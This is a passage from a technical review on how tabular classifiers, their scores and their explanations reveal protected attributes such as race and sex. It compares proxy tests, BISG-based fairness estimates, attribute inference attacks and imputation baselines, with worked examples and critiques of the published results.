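*The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) also warns about very selective processes. If the lender approved one person in 500 from group 1 and nobody from group 0, the success rates would break the 80% rule as badly as possible, yet guessing S from the decisions would have a balanced error of 49.9%. A high balanced error is therefore reassuring only if the assessor also knows the success rate.

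Feldman and colleagues tested their method on three tables: promotion exam results for 118 firefighters, 1,000 German credit records, and Adult. They also tested versions of each table with some or all of the information about the protected attribute removed. They compared how well a classifier could predict race, age or gender with how unequal predictions were on the table's original task. Except in a few borderline cases, no table that passed the test led to predictions that broke the 80% rule. But their method for altering the tables needed ordered values, so they first dropped every unordered categorical column. In Adult this would have removed "relationship" and "native country", where Sharma found the clearest proxies.

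### How far to trust a joint prediction

A successful prediction shows that the features reveal S, but a failed one may only mean that the assessor used the wrong model. In the example above, a linear model that adds separate effects for zone and for renting would find nothing, while a two-level decision tree could separate the groups completely. Feldman and colleagues point out that better classifiers make the test more sensitive, so a table that passed with logistic regression may need retesting with a stronger method.

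Adding columns doesn't always improve accuracy. Bertrand and Kamenica predicted political views more accurately from television programmes alone than from television, films and magazines together. The extra columns contained some information, but their models used it poorly. It is therefore worth testing sensible subsets of the columns as well as the full table.

Predicting the sensitive attribute accurately from all the features together doesn't show which ones are responsible. Dropping one column at a time and measuring the fall in accuracy can be misleading when many columns carry similar information. In the earlier example of a majority vote over 25 weak features, dropping any one of them lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point, so each looks harmless although together they make up the proxy. Dropping related columns as a group, such as everything about housing or everything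 about family, gives a better idea of which kinds of features carry the information.

### Whether the model uses the proxy

All these tests are run on the data, so they can show that a table contains a proxy but not whether the model uses it. The surnames in the lender's table may reveal a lot to someone who sees the table, but if the model gives them no weight, they may reveal nothing through its decisions. *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* similarly argues that whether a particular model reproduces bias is an empirical question that depends on both the data and the model.

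*Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines "proxy use" in a way that covers both conditions. A model engages in proxy use if a quantity it calculates on the way to its output is strongly associated with S and also causally influences that output. The quantity can be a single column or a combination that the model constructs, so the definition also covers proxies that no column reveals by itself.

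To measure a quantity's influence, the assessor replaces its value with a randomly chosen person's, leaves everything else alone, and counts how often the output changes. Suppose the lender's model ranks applicants on other grounds, then approves the top 80% in zone A and the top 20% in zone B. Swapping in a random person's zone changes the zone half of the time, and a changed zone changes the decision for the 60% of applicants who rank between the two cut-offs. The zone's influence is therefore 0.5 × 60% = 30%. The zone is also associated with group membership, so the model is using it as a proxy unless the assessor has set very high thresholds for association or influence.

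A lender might have a good reason to consider an applicant's zone, so Datta and his colleagues leave it to people to judge whether a use that meets the definition is acceptable. Their method also requires access to the model's internal calculations, which an outside assessor may not have.

Other definitions of "proxy" depend on why a feature predicts the outcome. Sharma cites one from the US Federal Reserve under which a feature is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely because of its association with a protected group. If length of credit history still predicts repayment among people of the same age, it is not a proxy for age under this definition, however well it reveals a person's age. Sharma rejects the definition because the same feature could be a proxy in one prediction task and not in another. The definition is also a problem for assessing privacy, because a feature's usefulness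 for predicting the outcome does not reduce how much it reveals about a sensitive attribute.

### When nobody has recorded the attribute

All of these methods require values of S for at least some people, and many organisations have never collected them. The US Internal Revenue Service, for example, does not record taxpayers' race. The usual substitute in the United States is BISG, the surname-and-address method that Kenny and colleagues used on voters in North Carolina. BISG is itself a form of attribute inference, but here it is used to check for unfairness.

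Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group 1, so the odds are 1.5 to 1. Living in zone A multiplies those odds by 2.33, giving odds of 3.5 to 1, or a probability of 78%. The calculation assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each group. A newer version of the method also uses first names.

In *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, Greenwald, Howell and colleagues studied small-business lending, where US regulators use BISG to check compliance with fair-lending law. BISG made large errors for Black Americans, which made racial gaps in loan approval look 43% smaller than they were. The errors were also related to people's social and economic position. Greenwald and colleagues estimate that regulating by self-reported race would increase lending to Black borrowers but also shift lending towards affluent areas.

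Elzayn, Black and colleagues, in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, show how to put limits on the true gap by estimating it in two ways. The "probabilistic" estimate counts each person partly in each group, so someone with a 70% probability of belonging to group 1 counts as 0.7 of a member of group 1 and 0.3 of a member of group 0. The "linear" estimate is the slope of a regression of the decisions on the probabilities.

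The two-zone town shows how the estimates differ. Suppose the assessor knows only the zones and gives everyone in zone A a 70% probability of belonging to group 1, and everyone in zone B a 30% probability. The table compares the lender's actual model with one that ignores the zone and approves 62% of group 1 and 38% of group 0 directly. The true gap in approval rates is 24 points for both models.

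| What drives the decision | Probabilistic estimate | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The zone | 24 points | 150 points |
| The group itself | 3.8 points | 24 points |

The probabilistic estimate is exact when the decision is based on the zone, but the linear estimate then gives an impossibly large gap. When the decision is based on the group, the linear estimate is exact and the probabilistic one misses most of the gap. An assessor who cannot see S cannot tell which case applies.

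The true gap lies between the two estimates if two conditions hold. Among people with the same estimated probability of belonging to group 1, those who actually belong to it must be approved more often. Among people in the same actual group, those with higher estimated probabilities must also be approved more often. If both relationships are reversed, the true gap still lies between the two estimates, but the upper limit becomes the lower one and vice versa. If only one is reversed, the true gap may lie outside them.

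Checking these conditions requires the true value of S for a small sample. Elzayn and colleagues describe two such samples. A lawsuit over housing advertisements led Meta to agree to measure racial disparities in how it delivers them, so it worked with the polling company YouGov to ask users for their race. Researchers studying tax audits matched some taxpayers to public voter registration records that include race. In tests on voter data and COMPAS, Elzayn and colleagues' limits were up to 5.5 times tighter than those from earlier methods.

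Estimated labels also affect the search for proxies. They pull a region's apparent share towards the base rate, so a real proxy can fall below the threshold. Sharma corrects for this by lowering the threshold to the share that a borderline proxy would be expected to show:

corrected T = T × μ₁ + (1 − T) × μ₀

Here μ₁ is the average estimated probability among people who really belong to the group, and μ₀ is the average among those who do not. If these are 0.9 and 0.1 and the original threshold is 95%, the corrected threshold is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%. Measuring the two averages also requires a sample of people whose S is known.

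The formula assumes that the estimates are equally good, on average, in every region of the feature under test. This assumption fails if the feature helped to produce the estimates, as when an assessor uses BISG to test ZIP codes. In the two-zone town, estimates based on zone average 0.58 in group 1 and 0.42 in group 0, so the correction would lower a threshold of 70% to about 53%. But the estimated share for each zone is already exact, so the lower threshold would wrongly count a zone where only 55% of people belonged to group 1 as a proxy.

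Greenwald and colleagues' findings suggest that the problem goes beyond ZIP codes. If BISG's errors are related to social and economic position, the assumption is also doubtful for income, education and home ownership, which are common in loan files. For these columns, an assessor is better off running the test on people who have stated their race than correcting the threshold for everyone else, even if the sample is much smaller.

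## Measuring what a classifier's outputs reveal about the people it scores

An assessor who has found proxies in the data still has to measure how much of their information about race, gender and age reaches the model's outputs. The relevant observer is the colleague from the lender example, who sees an applicant's output but none of the features.

### What a yes-or-no decision reveals

Someone who sees only a yes-or-no decision has four possible rules for guessing a person's group. Aalmoes and colleagues calculate the balanced accuracy of each. In the table, p₁ and p₀ are the approval rates in groups 1 and 0.

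| Rule | Correct in group 1 | Correct in group 0 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess group 1 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always guess group 0 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Guess group 1 if approved, group 0 if refused | p₁ | 1 − p₀ | ½(1 + p₁ − p₀) |
| Guess group 0 if approved, group 1 if refused | 1 − p₁ | p₀ | ½(1 + p₀ − p₁) |

The best rule guesses that approved people belong to whichever group has the higher approval rate. Its balanced accuracy is

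½(1 + |p₁ − p₀|)

where |p₁ − p₀| is the demographic parity gap. Choosing among the four rules at random cannot beat this, because the result is an average of their scores. For the two-zone town's gap of 0.24, the formula gives the colleague's 62%.

This result holds for any model and any data. A lender can therefore measure how much its decisions reveal by counting approvals in each group, without building an attack. An attacker only needs to know which group has the higher approval rate, so auxiliary data from another town or an earlier year is enough, as long as the same group has the higher rate there.

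Because the lender's counts come from a sample, the 24-point gap is an estimate. With 500 applicants in each group, its 95% margin of error is about 6 points either way, which puts the best attack between 59% and 65%. When the true gap is close to zero, the formula tends to overstate the leak because chance differences count as leakage. Testing the attack rule on new people avoids this error. Aalmoes and colleagues found that for models with almost no gap, the rule that looked best on the attacker's data could score below 50% on new people.

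Models with more than two possible outputs allow far more rules for guessing a person's group from the output. With two groups and the 100 surgical procedures in Texas-100X, there are 2^100 such rules, and Aalmoes and colleagues leave an efficient search to future work. Balanced accuracy doesn't require a search, because the best rule assigns each output to the group that receives it at the higher rate.

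### What a score adds

The same rule works for soft scores. Its accuracy depends on the total variation distance between the two groups' scores, which is half the sum, over all scores, of the absolute difference between the shares of each group with that score. It is 0 if the groups' scores have the same distribution and 1 if the groups have no scores in common.

del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, proved that the lowest possible balanced error when guessing S from a set of features is ½(1 − distance). A score can take the place of the features in this result, so the best balanced accuracy from a score is

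½(1 + total variation distance)

The lender's score is 0.8 for 70% of group 1 and 30% of group 0, and 0.2 for everyone else. The groups differ by 40 percentage points at each score, so the distance is ½(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4 and the best balanced accuracy is 70%. For a yes-or-no decision, the distance is the demographic parity gap, which gives the earlier formula.

Scores can reveal group membership even when the groups have the same average score. Suppose a different model gives only three scores:

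| Score | Share of group 1 | Share of group 0 | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 40% | Group 0 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 20% | Group 1 |
| 0.9 | 20% | 40% | Group 0 |

A classifier might give a middle score to 60% of group 1 and 20% of group 0, and split the rest of each group evenly between a low and a high score, so that both groups average 0.5. Guessing group 1 for everyone with the middle score is then right for 60% of group 1 and 80% of group 0, a balanced accuracy of 70%, even though the AUC of the raw score for telling the groups apart is 0.5, no better than chance. If a lender approved everyone above a cut-off, the groups' approval rates would differ by 20 points wherever the cut-off fell between these scores, so guessing group from the decisions would reach a balanced accuracy of only 60%. An assessor who tested only the decisions, or relied on the AUC of the raw score, would underestimate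 how much the scores reveal about group membership.

The distance also limits how unequal decisions based on the scores can be. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) proves that the best possible attack's success limits the demographic parity gap of any classifier that uses the same information. If the best attack on a score has a balanced accuracy of 70%, no decision rule that uses only that score can produce a gap above 40 percentage points. The lender would reach this limit if it approved everyone in zone A and nobody in zone B. As when predicting S from a whole table, a weak attack can fail where a stronger one would succeed, so its failure doesn't guarantee a small gap.

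### Running the test

Real scores often have many decimal places, so nearly every person in a sample may have a unique one. Comparing the groups score by score would then make them look perfectly separable. To avoid this, the assessor fits an attack on some people and tests it on others. Aalmoes and colleagues call their version AdaptAIA. It has four steps:

1. Collect the target model's outputs for people whose S is known and who were not in its training data.
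2. For soft scores, train an attack model on some of these people to estimate the probability of each group from the score. For hard decisions, choose the best of the four rules.
3. For soft scores, choose how high the estimated probability must be before the attack guesses group 1.
4. Apply the attack to the remaining people, compare its guesses with their true S, and calculate the balanced accuracy.

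Aalmoes and colleagues used 30,940 records from the Adult census data. They trained a neural network on 24,752 of them to predict income, without race or sex as inputs. They then fitted the attack on another 4,950 and tested it on the remaining 1,238. They averaged the results of ten runs with different splits.

In the third step, they choose the threshold that comes closest to finding everyone in group 1 without any false alarms. They do this by minimising (1 − TPR)² + FPR², where TPR is the share of group 1 that the attack identifies correctly and FPR is the share of group 0 that it wrongly places in group 1. Balanced accuracy is ½(1 + TPR − FPR), so an assessor who reports it could instead maximise TPR − FPR. The two methods sometimes choose different thresholds, and AdaptAIA may then slightly understate the leak.

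The attacker has data from the same population as the target model's training data, which makes the attack easier. An assessor who thinks this is unrealistic can fit the attack on data from people in another place. For example, Aalmoes and colleagues trained a target model on Alabama census data and gave the attacker data from one other state at a time.

### How the default threshold hid the leak

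Earlier attacks guessed whichever group the attack model gave a probability above 50%. This works badly when one group is much larger. Suppose group 1 makes up 10% of the lender's applicants. Someone with a score of 0.8 then has a 21% chance of belonging to group 1, and someone with a score of 0.2 has a 4.5% chance. Neither probability reaches 50%, so the attack guesses group 0 for everybody, and its balanced accuracy of 50% makes the classifier appear to leak nothing.

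Lowering the threshold to 10%, the group's share of applicants, solves the problem. The attack then guesses group 1 for everyone with the higher score and group 0 for everyone else, and its balanced accuracy is 70%, even though the score contains the same information at both thresholds.

Aalmoes and colleagues compared AdaptAIA with attacks that use the default threshold. Neither the target models nor their outputs had any protection. The table gives the results in balanced accuracy.

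| Data and attribute | Size of larger group | Decisions, default | Decisions, AdaptAIA | Scores, default | Scores, AdaptAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | 90% | 50% | 56% | 50% | 61% |
| Adult, sex | 68% | 50% | 58% | 56% | 68% |
| COMPAS, race | 51% | 62% | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| COMPAS, sex | 81% | 50% | 57% | 50% | 57% |
| MEPS, race | 64% | 51% | 53% | 52% | 60% |
| MEPS, sex | 53% | 55% | 55% | 55% | 62% |

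An assessor using the default threshold would have concluded that the income model revealed nothing about race, whether it released decisions or scores. The tuned attack reached 56% from decisions and 61% from scores. The 56% corresponds to a demographic parity gap of about 12 points. For sex, the attack reached 58% from decisions and 68% from scores.

Most of the table fits the explanation that unequal group sizes hid the leak. Tuning the threshold made no difference for race in COMPAS, where the two groups are almost equal, but added 7 points for sex, where 81% of the defendants are men. Sex in MEPS is an exception, because tuning the attack that uses scores added 7 points even though the groups are nearly equal. The attack model's probabilities may have been inaccurate, so it makes sense to tune the threshold even for groups of similar size.

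Releasing scores instead of decisions made the attack 5 to 10 points more accurate on Adult and 7 points more accurate on MEPS, but made no difference on COMPAS. The lender therefore has to test both to find out how much leakage it would remove by replacing scores with decisions.

Some of these test sets are small. Each COMPAS test set has 247 people, only about 47 of them women, so sampling alone gives the balanced accuracy for sex a standard error of about 4 points in a single run. For race in Adult, with about 124 non-white people in the test set, the standard error is a little over 2 points. Averaging ten runs reduces this noise, but a result of 53% from a single run is weak evidence of leakage.

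The attack on Adult also reveals less about an individual's race than about their sex, because the groups differ in size. If it were as accurate for white people as for non-white people, and as accurate for men as for women, only about 15% of the people it labelled non-white would be non-white, while about half of those it labelled female would be female.

### Explanations can reveal more than predictions

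Some services also explain their outputs by listing how much each feature raised or lowered a person's score. The list can reveal more than the score alone, because the score combines these contributions into one number.

Suppose the lender starts each applicant at 0.5, then adds 0.2 for living in zone A or subtracts 0.2 for living in zone B. It also adds 0.2 for having a steady job or subtracts 0.2 for not having one. Half the people of each group in each zone have steady jobs. A score of 0.5 doesn't reveal the zone, because it could belong to someone in zone A without a steady job or someone in zone B with one. Guessing an applicant's group from the score alone has a balanced accuracy of at most 60%. An explanation that lists "zone: +0.2" reveals the zone, and having such explanations raises the maximum to 70%.

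An attacker who sees the explanation still cannot exceed 70% in this example, because the zone is the only feature related to group membership. The explanation is dangerous because it gives the colleague some or all of what the neighbour knows.

Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, tested whether explanations of a classifier's outputs reveal race and sex. They used Adult, COMPAS, a survey of 21,790 law students and a table of 30,000 credit card customers. They trained neural networks on 70% of each dataset and explained the outputs with four standard methods. They then trained attack models on half of the remaining people to predict race and sex from the explanations, and tested these models on the other half.

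Duddu and Boutet measured the attack's success with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of people the attack places in a group who belong to it) and recall (the share of the group's members that the attack finds). When the target model used race and sex as inputs, the F1 score for race in COMPAS was between 0.95 and 1.00. This is unsurprising, because the explanation included race's own contribution to the output. When they removed race and sex from the model, the score fell to between 0.63 and 0.65.

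An F1 score can be high simply because the target group is large. On Adult, the attack had an F1 score of 0.92 to 0.94 for race even without race in the model. But if 90% of people are white, labelling everyone white gives a precision of 90%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of about 0.95. The attack's high score therefore doesn't show that the explanations reveal race.

The evidence for sex on Adult is better. Labelling everyone male would give an F1 score of about 0.80, the same as an earlier attack that used predictions. Attacks that used explanations scored 0.82 to 0.85, with precision of 0.78 to 0.80, compared with 0.69 for the earlier attack. About 67% of the people in Adult are men, so these figures imply a balanced accuracy of roughly 70% from explanations and 54% from predictions.

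Much of that difference may come from the choice of threshold. Duddu and Boutet chose theirs to maximise F1, and their attack on predictions labelled almost everyone male. Aalmoes and colleagues chose theirs to balance errors between the groups and got 68% from scores alone. They used a smaller target model and split the data differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that explanations add much less than 16 points.

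When Duddu and Boutet removed race and sex from the model, attacks using explanations clearly outperformed attacks using predictions only on Adult. The two kinds of attack had about the same F1 scores on COMPAS, and on the law school and credit card data explanations did no better than predictions and sometimes worse. Later work makes broader claims than these results support. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review, describes explanations as an effective target for attacks compared with predictions, and Oksuz and colleagues write that explanations outperformed predictions in the settings that Duddu and Boutet studied.

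Another result suggests that the attack models did not use all the available information. When Duddu and Boutet gave the attacker predictions as well as explanations, the F1 score for inferring sex on Adult fell from 0.82 to 0.69 with one explanation method. Extra information cannot hurt the best possible attack, because the attacker can always ignore it. The fall must come from how they trained or tuned the attack model, so their results are lower limits on what explanations reveal.

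Duddu and Boutet also argue that the models had memorised private information, because they found correlations close to zero between S and the other attributes. But a model that does not receive S can only pass on what a new person's other features reveal about it, and a single value, such as "Husband" in the Adult dataset, can reveal S even when the average correlation is near zero.

In some cases, an explanation reveals the features exactly. For a linear model, a feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the average value. Anyone who knows the weight and the average can calculate the person's value from the contribution. Oksuz and colleagues describe a proof by Toma and Kikuchi that the inputs to a linear regression can be perfectly reconstructed from exact Shapley values, which use game theory to divide a prediction among its features.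 They also describe an attack by Luo and colleagues on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The attacker submitted their own data to learn how explanations relate to features, then used another person's explanation to estimate that person's features.

These attacks work on people who were never in the training data. If a lender sends an applicant an explanation report and the report leaks, it can reveal private information even if the model has memorised nothing. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Dara and colleagues, 2025) used Duddu and Boutet's attack to test ways of protecting explanations, and the best protection reduced the risk by about half.

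To measure what explanations add, Oksuz and colleagues recommend running the same attack with and without them. The attacker should have the same auxiliary data, number of queries and access to predictions in both runs. For S, the assessor should also tune the threshold the same way in both runs and report balanced accuracy. Otherwise, an improvement in the attack itself can be mistaken for leakage from the explanations.

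### Models trained to leak

The leakage described so far is an accidental result of correlations in the data, but a model's provider could also create it on purpose. *Honest-but-Curious Nets* (Malekzadeh, Borovykh and Gündüz, 2021) studies a provider that trains a classifier to do its advertised job accurately while also encoding a sensitive attribute in its outputs. The provider can then read the attribute from the outputs even if the user keeps their data and all the model's internal calculations private.

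This is possible because a decision depends only on which side of a cut-off the score falls, so the exact score can carry other information without changing the decision. Scores of 0.7 and 0.9 may both mean "yes" to the user, but the provider may learn different things about the person from each.

Malekzadeh and his colleagues tested the idea on photographs of faces, not on tables. An ordinary gender classifier had an AUC of 0.97, and its outputs were no better than chance for telling whether someone was white. A model trained to leak race had an AUC of 0.94 for gender and 0.89 for race. In another experiment, an ordinary smile detector was right about 92% of the time, and an attack on its outputs correctly identified whether the person was male 68% of the time. Always answering "not male" would have been right for about 67% of the training images. Training the detector to leak this attribute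 raised the attack's accuracy to as much as 96% and lowered the detector's own accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Malekzadeh and colleagues found little accidental leakage from the outputs of ordinary two-class models beyond the known correlations in the data. An attack on the smile detector could tell whether someone's mouth was open about 79% of the time, but guessing from whether the person was really smiling would have been right for about 78% of the training images.

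A provider has less room to do this with a yes-or-no decision. The formula ½(1 + gap) holds whatever the provider intends, so anything a single decision reveals about group membership must appear as a difference in approval rates. If the lender buys a model and finds that it approves men and women at equal rates, a single decision from that model cannot reveal an applicant's sex, but the scores still could.

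If the model does not receive S, the features also limit how much its outputs can reveal about S, even if the provider is dishonest. In the two-zone town, encoding the zone in the score could raise the best balanced accuracy for predicting S from 62% to at most 70%. Photographs allow much more leakage because a face reveals gender clearly. Tables vary, but in Adult, marital and family details reveal many people's sex, so a dishonest provider's income model would have plenty of information to encode. An assessor can estimate this limit by training a model to predict S from all the features together.

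A low score on an ordinary test is therefore better evidence about a model the lender trained itself than about one from a provider it doesn't trust. The assessor's attack may test for the wrong pattern. In the three-score example, an attack that used a single cut-off on the score would do so. A flexible attack model and plenty of test data reduce this risk.

It is hard to know which attribute to test for, because a model that passes a test for race may still reveal marital status, and assessors can only check attributes for which they have labels. Malekzadeh and colleagues point out that the providers often hold the best labelled data. They also found no simple way to distinguish a model trained to leak from an ordinary one. Training a new model to imitate the first one's outputs does not reliably remove the hidden information. In their experiments, the new model's outputs leaked it too.

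## Testing whether the model exposes the people in its training data

Some models take the sensitive attribute S as an input. For example, a hospital may have good medical reasons to give its model a patient's sex. The output can then depend directly on S, so even the neighbour who knows every other feature might learn something about S from the output.

To test whether such a model exposes the people in its training data, an assessor needs two of the comparisons made for the warfarin attack. The first compares the attack's results on people in the training data with the guesses of someone who doesn't have the model. The second compares them with the results of the same attack on people outside the training data.

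### Querying one record under each value of S

The 2014 warfarin attack favoured genotypes that were common and made the model's predicted dose match the real one. A classifier predicts a category, so an attacker can't measure how close a prediction came. Mehnaz and colleagues explain that Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart solved this in 2015 by using the model's error rates. The attacker submits a person's record once with each value of S and notes the prediction the model returns. For each value, the attacker multiplies how common it is by how often people with the same true outcome get that prediction, then guesses the value with the largest product.

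Suppose a bank's model uses marital status to predict who will repay a loan. 30% of the bank's borrowers are married and the rest are single, and the model predicts "repay" for 90% of the people who do repay. The attacker knows that one borrower repaid and tests that person's record as both married and single. For each version, the attacker multiplies the share of borrowers with that status by the rate at which the model makes that prediction for people who repay. If the model predicts "repay" for the married version and "default" for the single version, the products are 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, so the attacker guesses "married". If it predicts "repay" for both, the products are 0.27 and 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, so the attacker guesses "single".

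When the two predictions agree, this attack picks the more common value, so it almost never finds members of a small group. Mehnaz and colleagues tried it on a neural network that predicts how happy people are in their marriages, trained on 15,235 people from the US General Social Survey. The sensitive attribute was whether someone had watched an X-rated film in the past year, and 20% had. The attack answered "yes" for six people and was right about one of them.

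Yeom and colleagues proposed a different version in 2018 that uses a membership test to guess whether a particular record was in the training data. The attacker tests the record under each value of S and picks the most common value that passes. A record passes if the model is confident enough in its true outcome. Jayaraman and Evans report that Yeom and colleagues also proved that the success of attribute inference is limited by the success of membership inference. This result applies to Yeom and colleagues' own measure of success, the gap in accuracy between people inside and outside the training data.

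In *On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) reached the stronger conclusion that membership attacks could not reveal S, even on models that were vulnerable to ordinary membership tests. An ordinary test only has to distinguish a training record from another person's record. To reveal S, an attack has to distinguish the record from a near copy with one value changed, such as the same borrower listed as single instead of married, and the attacks could not do this. Attackers could sometimes infer a value close to the true one, which helps with age but not with a yes-or-no attribute.

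Mehnaz and colleagues' confidence-based attack doesn't require a membership test or knowledge of how common each value is. The table shows the attack on three borrowers, all of whom repaid.

| Prediction with "married" | Prediction with "single" | Rule | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repay, 80% confident | Default, 60% confident | Only one prediction is right, so choose its value | Married |
| Repay, 90% confident | Repay, 70% confident | Both are right, so choose the more confident one | Married |
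| Default, 55% confident | Default, 80% confident | Both are wrong, so choose the less confident one | Married |

Their label-only attack works without confidence scores:

1. Query every record under each value of S, and keep the records for which only one value gives the right prediction.
2. Label each of these records with that value, and train an attack model to predict S from the other features and the true outcome.
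3. Apply the attack model to everyone, including people for whom the target model's prediction was the same under every value.

This attack performed about as well as the confidence-based one. Rounding or hiding the scores does not stop it, but the attacker needs to know the true outcomes of the people in the training data. The labels from the first two steps also contain errors. For a decision tree trained on Adult, the attacker could label 9,263 of 35,222 records, and 78% of those labels were correct. For the marriage model, the attacker could label only 1,011 of 15,235 records, and 56% of those labels were correct.

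### How much the true outcome gives away

Mehnaz and colleagues' clearest success was on the Adult dataset, where the sensitive attribute was whether someone was married or single. They removed the "relationship" column because the values "husband" and "wife" would have revealed the answer. The confidence-based attack on the decision tree was right for 70.3% of the training records, compared with 52% for guessing "single" every time. They concluded that releasing the model would give an attacker a significant advantage.

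Their results for each income group suggest a simpler explanation.

| True income | People | Share the attack called married | Share actually married |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above $50,000 | 8,773 | 99% | 86% |
| $50,000 or less | 26,449 | 1% | 35% |

The attack labelled almost every high earner married and almost everyone else single. Applying that rule without the model would have been right for 70.1% of people, only 0.2 points less than the attack. Both the rule and the attack need each person's income category. Beyond that, the rule requires only the common knowledge that high earners are usually married.

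The label-only attack also relied mainly on income, which accounted for about 90% of the total feature importance in its attack model. Hiding nine other features from the attacker barely affected the attack's performance. Mehnaz and colleagues found that their attacks worked equally well on 10,000 people left out of the training data. The attacks on Adult therefore provide little evidence that the model exposed the people it was trained on.

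Mehnaz and colleagues got a more worrying result from a much smaller table. They trained a decision tree on survey answers from 331 people to predict how they liked their steak cooked, then tried to infer which of four age groups each person belonged to. The confidence-based attack was right 47% of the time, compared with 28% for always guessing the most common group. For 75 people, the tree predicted their steak preference correctly when given only one of the four age groups, and the label-only attack correctly inferred the age group of 72 of them.

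Steak preferences and a few other answers are unlikely to predict age that well. A decision tree can keep splitting a small table until some branches describe only one or two people, so this tree had probably memorised details of individual records. The table was too small for Mehnaz and colleagues to leave anyone out of the training data, so they could not confirm this by testing the attack on other people.

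### Comparing the attacks with imputation

Mehnaz and colleagues compared their attacks with random guessing and with always guessing the most common value. Jayaraman and Evans used a stronger baseline, a neural network trained separately to impute S. Their target models were neural networks trained on 50,000 records each from Census-19 and Texas-100X, with S as an input. They also built a combined attack, which multiplies the imputer's probability for each value of S by the target model's confidence in the true outcome.

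The table shows how often each method guessed correctly.

| Method | Census-19, gender | Census-19, race | Texas-100X, gender | Texas-100X, ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the commonest value | 52% | 78% | 62% | 72% |
| Imputation | 59% | 82% | 66% | 72% |
| Yeom and colleagues' attack | 57% | 65% | 57% | 58% |
| Mehnaz and colleagues' confidence-based attack | 63% | 6% | 59% | 60% |
| Combined attack | 64% | 83% | 68% | 74% |

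In three of the four columns, the two earlier attacks did worse than always guessing the most common value. The confidence-based attack ignores how common each value is, which may explain why it scored 6% for race, which has seven possible values. The combined attack beat imputation by only one or two points in those columns. Jayaraman and Evans conclude that attacks using only a model's outputs reveal little that an attacker could not infer without the model.

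Gender in Census-19 fits this conclusion less well, because the confidence-based attack beat imputation by four points and the combined attack beat it by five. Some of that difference may arise because the query attacks use each person's true income category, while Jayaraman and Evans's formula for imputation uses only the other features. Giving the imputer the true income category too would make the comparison fairer.

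More recent experiments also show little difference between the attacks and imputation. In *Can we estimate privacy vulnerability of individual records?* (2026), Kabir, Sultana and colleagues tried to infer patients' sex in Texas-100X and people's marital status in the other two tables.

| Method | Texas-100X | Census-19 | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-based attack | 68.6% | 66.4% | 70.0% |
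| Label-only attack | 70.4% | 69.8% | 70.6% |
| Imputation | 69.0% | 65.8% | 66.3% |

The attacks lead by about four points in places, but the way Kabir and colleagues drew their samples makes this less impressive. They selected 50,000 records each from Texas-100X and Census-19 so that the correlation between S and the outcome was 0.4 in size. Each sample also had equal numbers of people with each value of S and with each outcome. Under these conditions, someone who knows only a person's outcome, and which value of S usually goes with it, can guess S with an accuracy of

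½(1 + |correlation|) = ½(1 + 0.4) = 70%

This is the formula for the colleague's best guess from a yes-or-no decision, with the true outcome replacing the decision. When both variables are evenly split, their correlation equals the gap between the groups. Neither attack beat this 70% by more than half a percentage point on either table, and on Adult the income rule reaches 70.1%. The attacks beat imputation mainly because the imputer was weak.

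In *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025) deliberately weakened the imputer by training it on data that differed from the target model's training data, because a real attacker would rarely have a perfect match. On the Adult dataset, an imputer trained on matching data guessed marital status correctly 74.5% of the time, better than either attack, while one trained on mismatched data was right 65.1% of the time. When only 10% or 20% of the people in the imputer's data were married, it did worse than both attacks, even with 5,000 records.

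They therefore argue that an imputer with mismatched data is the realistic baseline. This is reasonable for confidential data, but it can underestimate the attacker. For example, the share of adults who are married is published, so an attacker whose sample contained too few married people could weight them more heavily.

Whether an attack beats imputation can also depend on the measure. When Kabir and colleagues tried to infer race in four categories from Census-19, the label-only attack was more accurate than imputation (71.6% against 67.6%) but had a lower F1 score (41% against 47%).

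### Attackers with little data

The size of the attacker's dataset also matters. Jayaraman and Evans gave attackers 5,000, 500 or 50 records with known values of S. From 10,000 people in the training data, each attacker had to pick the 100 most likely to belong to a particular group. The group was Hispanic patients in Texas-100X (28% of the total) and Asian people in Census-19 (6%).

Some attackers saw only the model's outputs, while others had "white-box" access to the network's internal calculations. The white-box attackers took their own records, changed everyone's ethnicity to Hispanic (or race to Asian), and ran the records through the network. They then found the ten neurons, the network's computing units, that were most active for people who really belonged to the group. They used the activity in these neurons to score each of the 10,000 people, and combined that score with the imputer's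 prediction.

The table shows how many of the 100 people they picked belonged to the group, averaged over five runs.

| Table and method | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas-100X, imputation | 62 | 39 | 24 |
| Texas-100X, imputation and outputs | 60 | 42 | 33 |
| Texas-100X, imputation and internal calculations | 64 | 51 | 50 |
| Census-19, imputation | 91 | 25 | 55 |
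| Census-19, imputation and outputs | 89 | 27 | 60 |
| Census-19, imputation and internal calculations | 87 | 85 | 73 |

With 5,000 records, access to the model made almost no difference. With 50 records, white-box access raised the number of correct picks in Texas-100X from 24 to 50. Seeing the model's outputs helped much less, and most of those gains were within the margin of error. Without an imputer, using the outputs was no better than picking people at random.

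The 60-point gap in Census-19 with 500 records probably overstates how much the model adds. The imputer got 55 right with 50 records but only 25 with 500, which suggests that something went wrong in training it on the larger set. An attacker with 500 records could have used only 50 of them, and against a score of 55 the gap would be 30 points.

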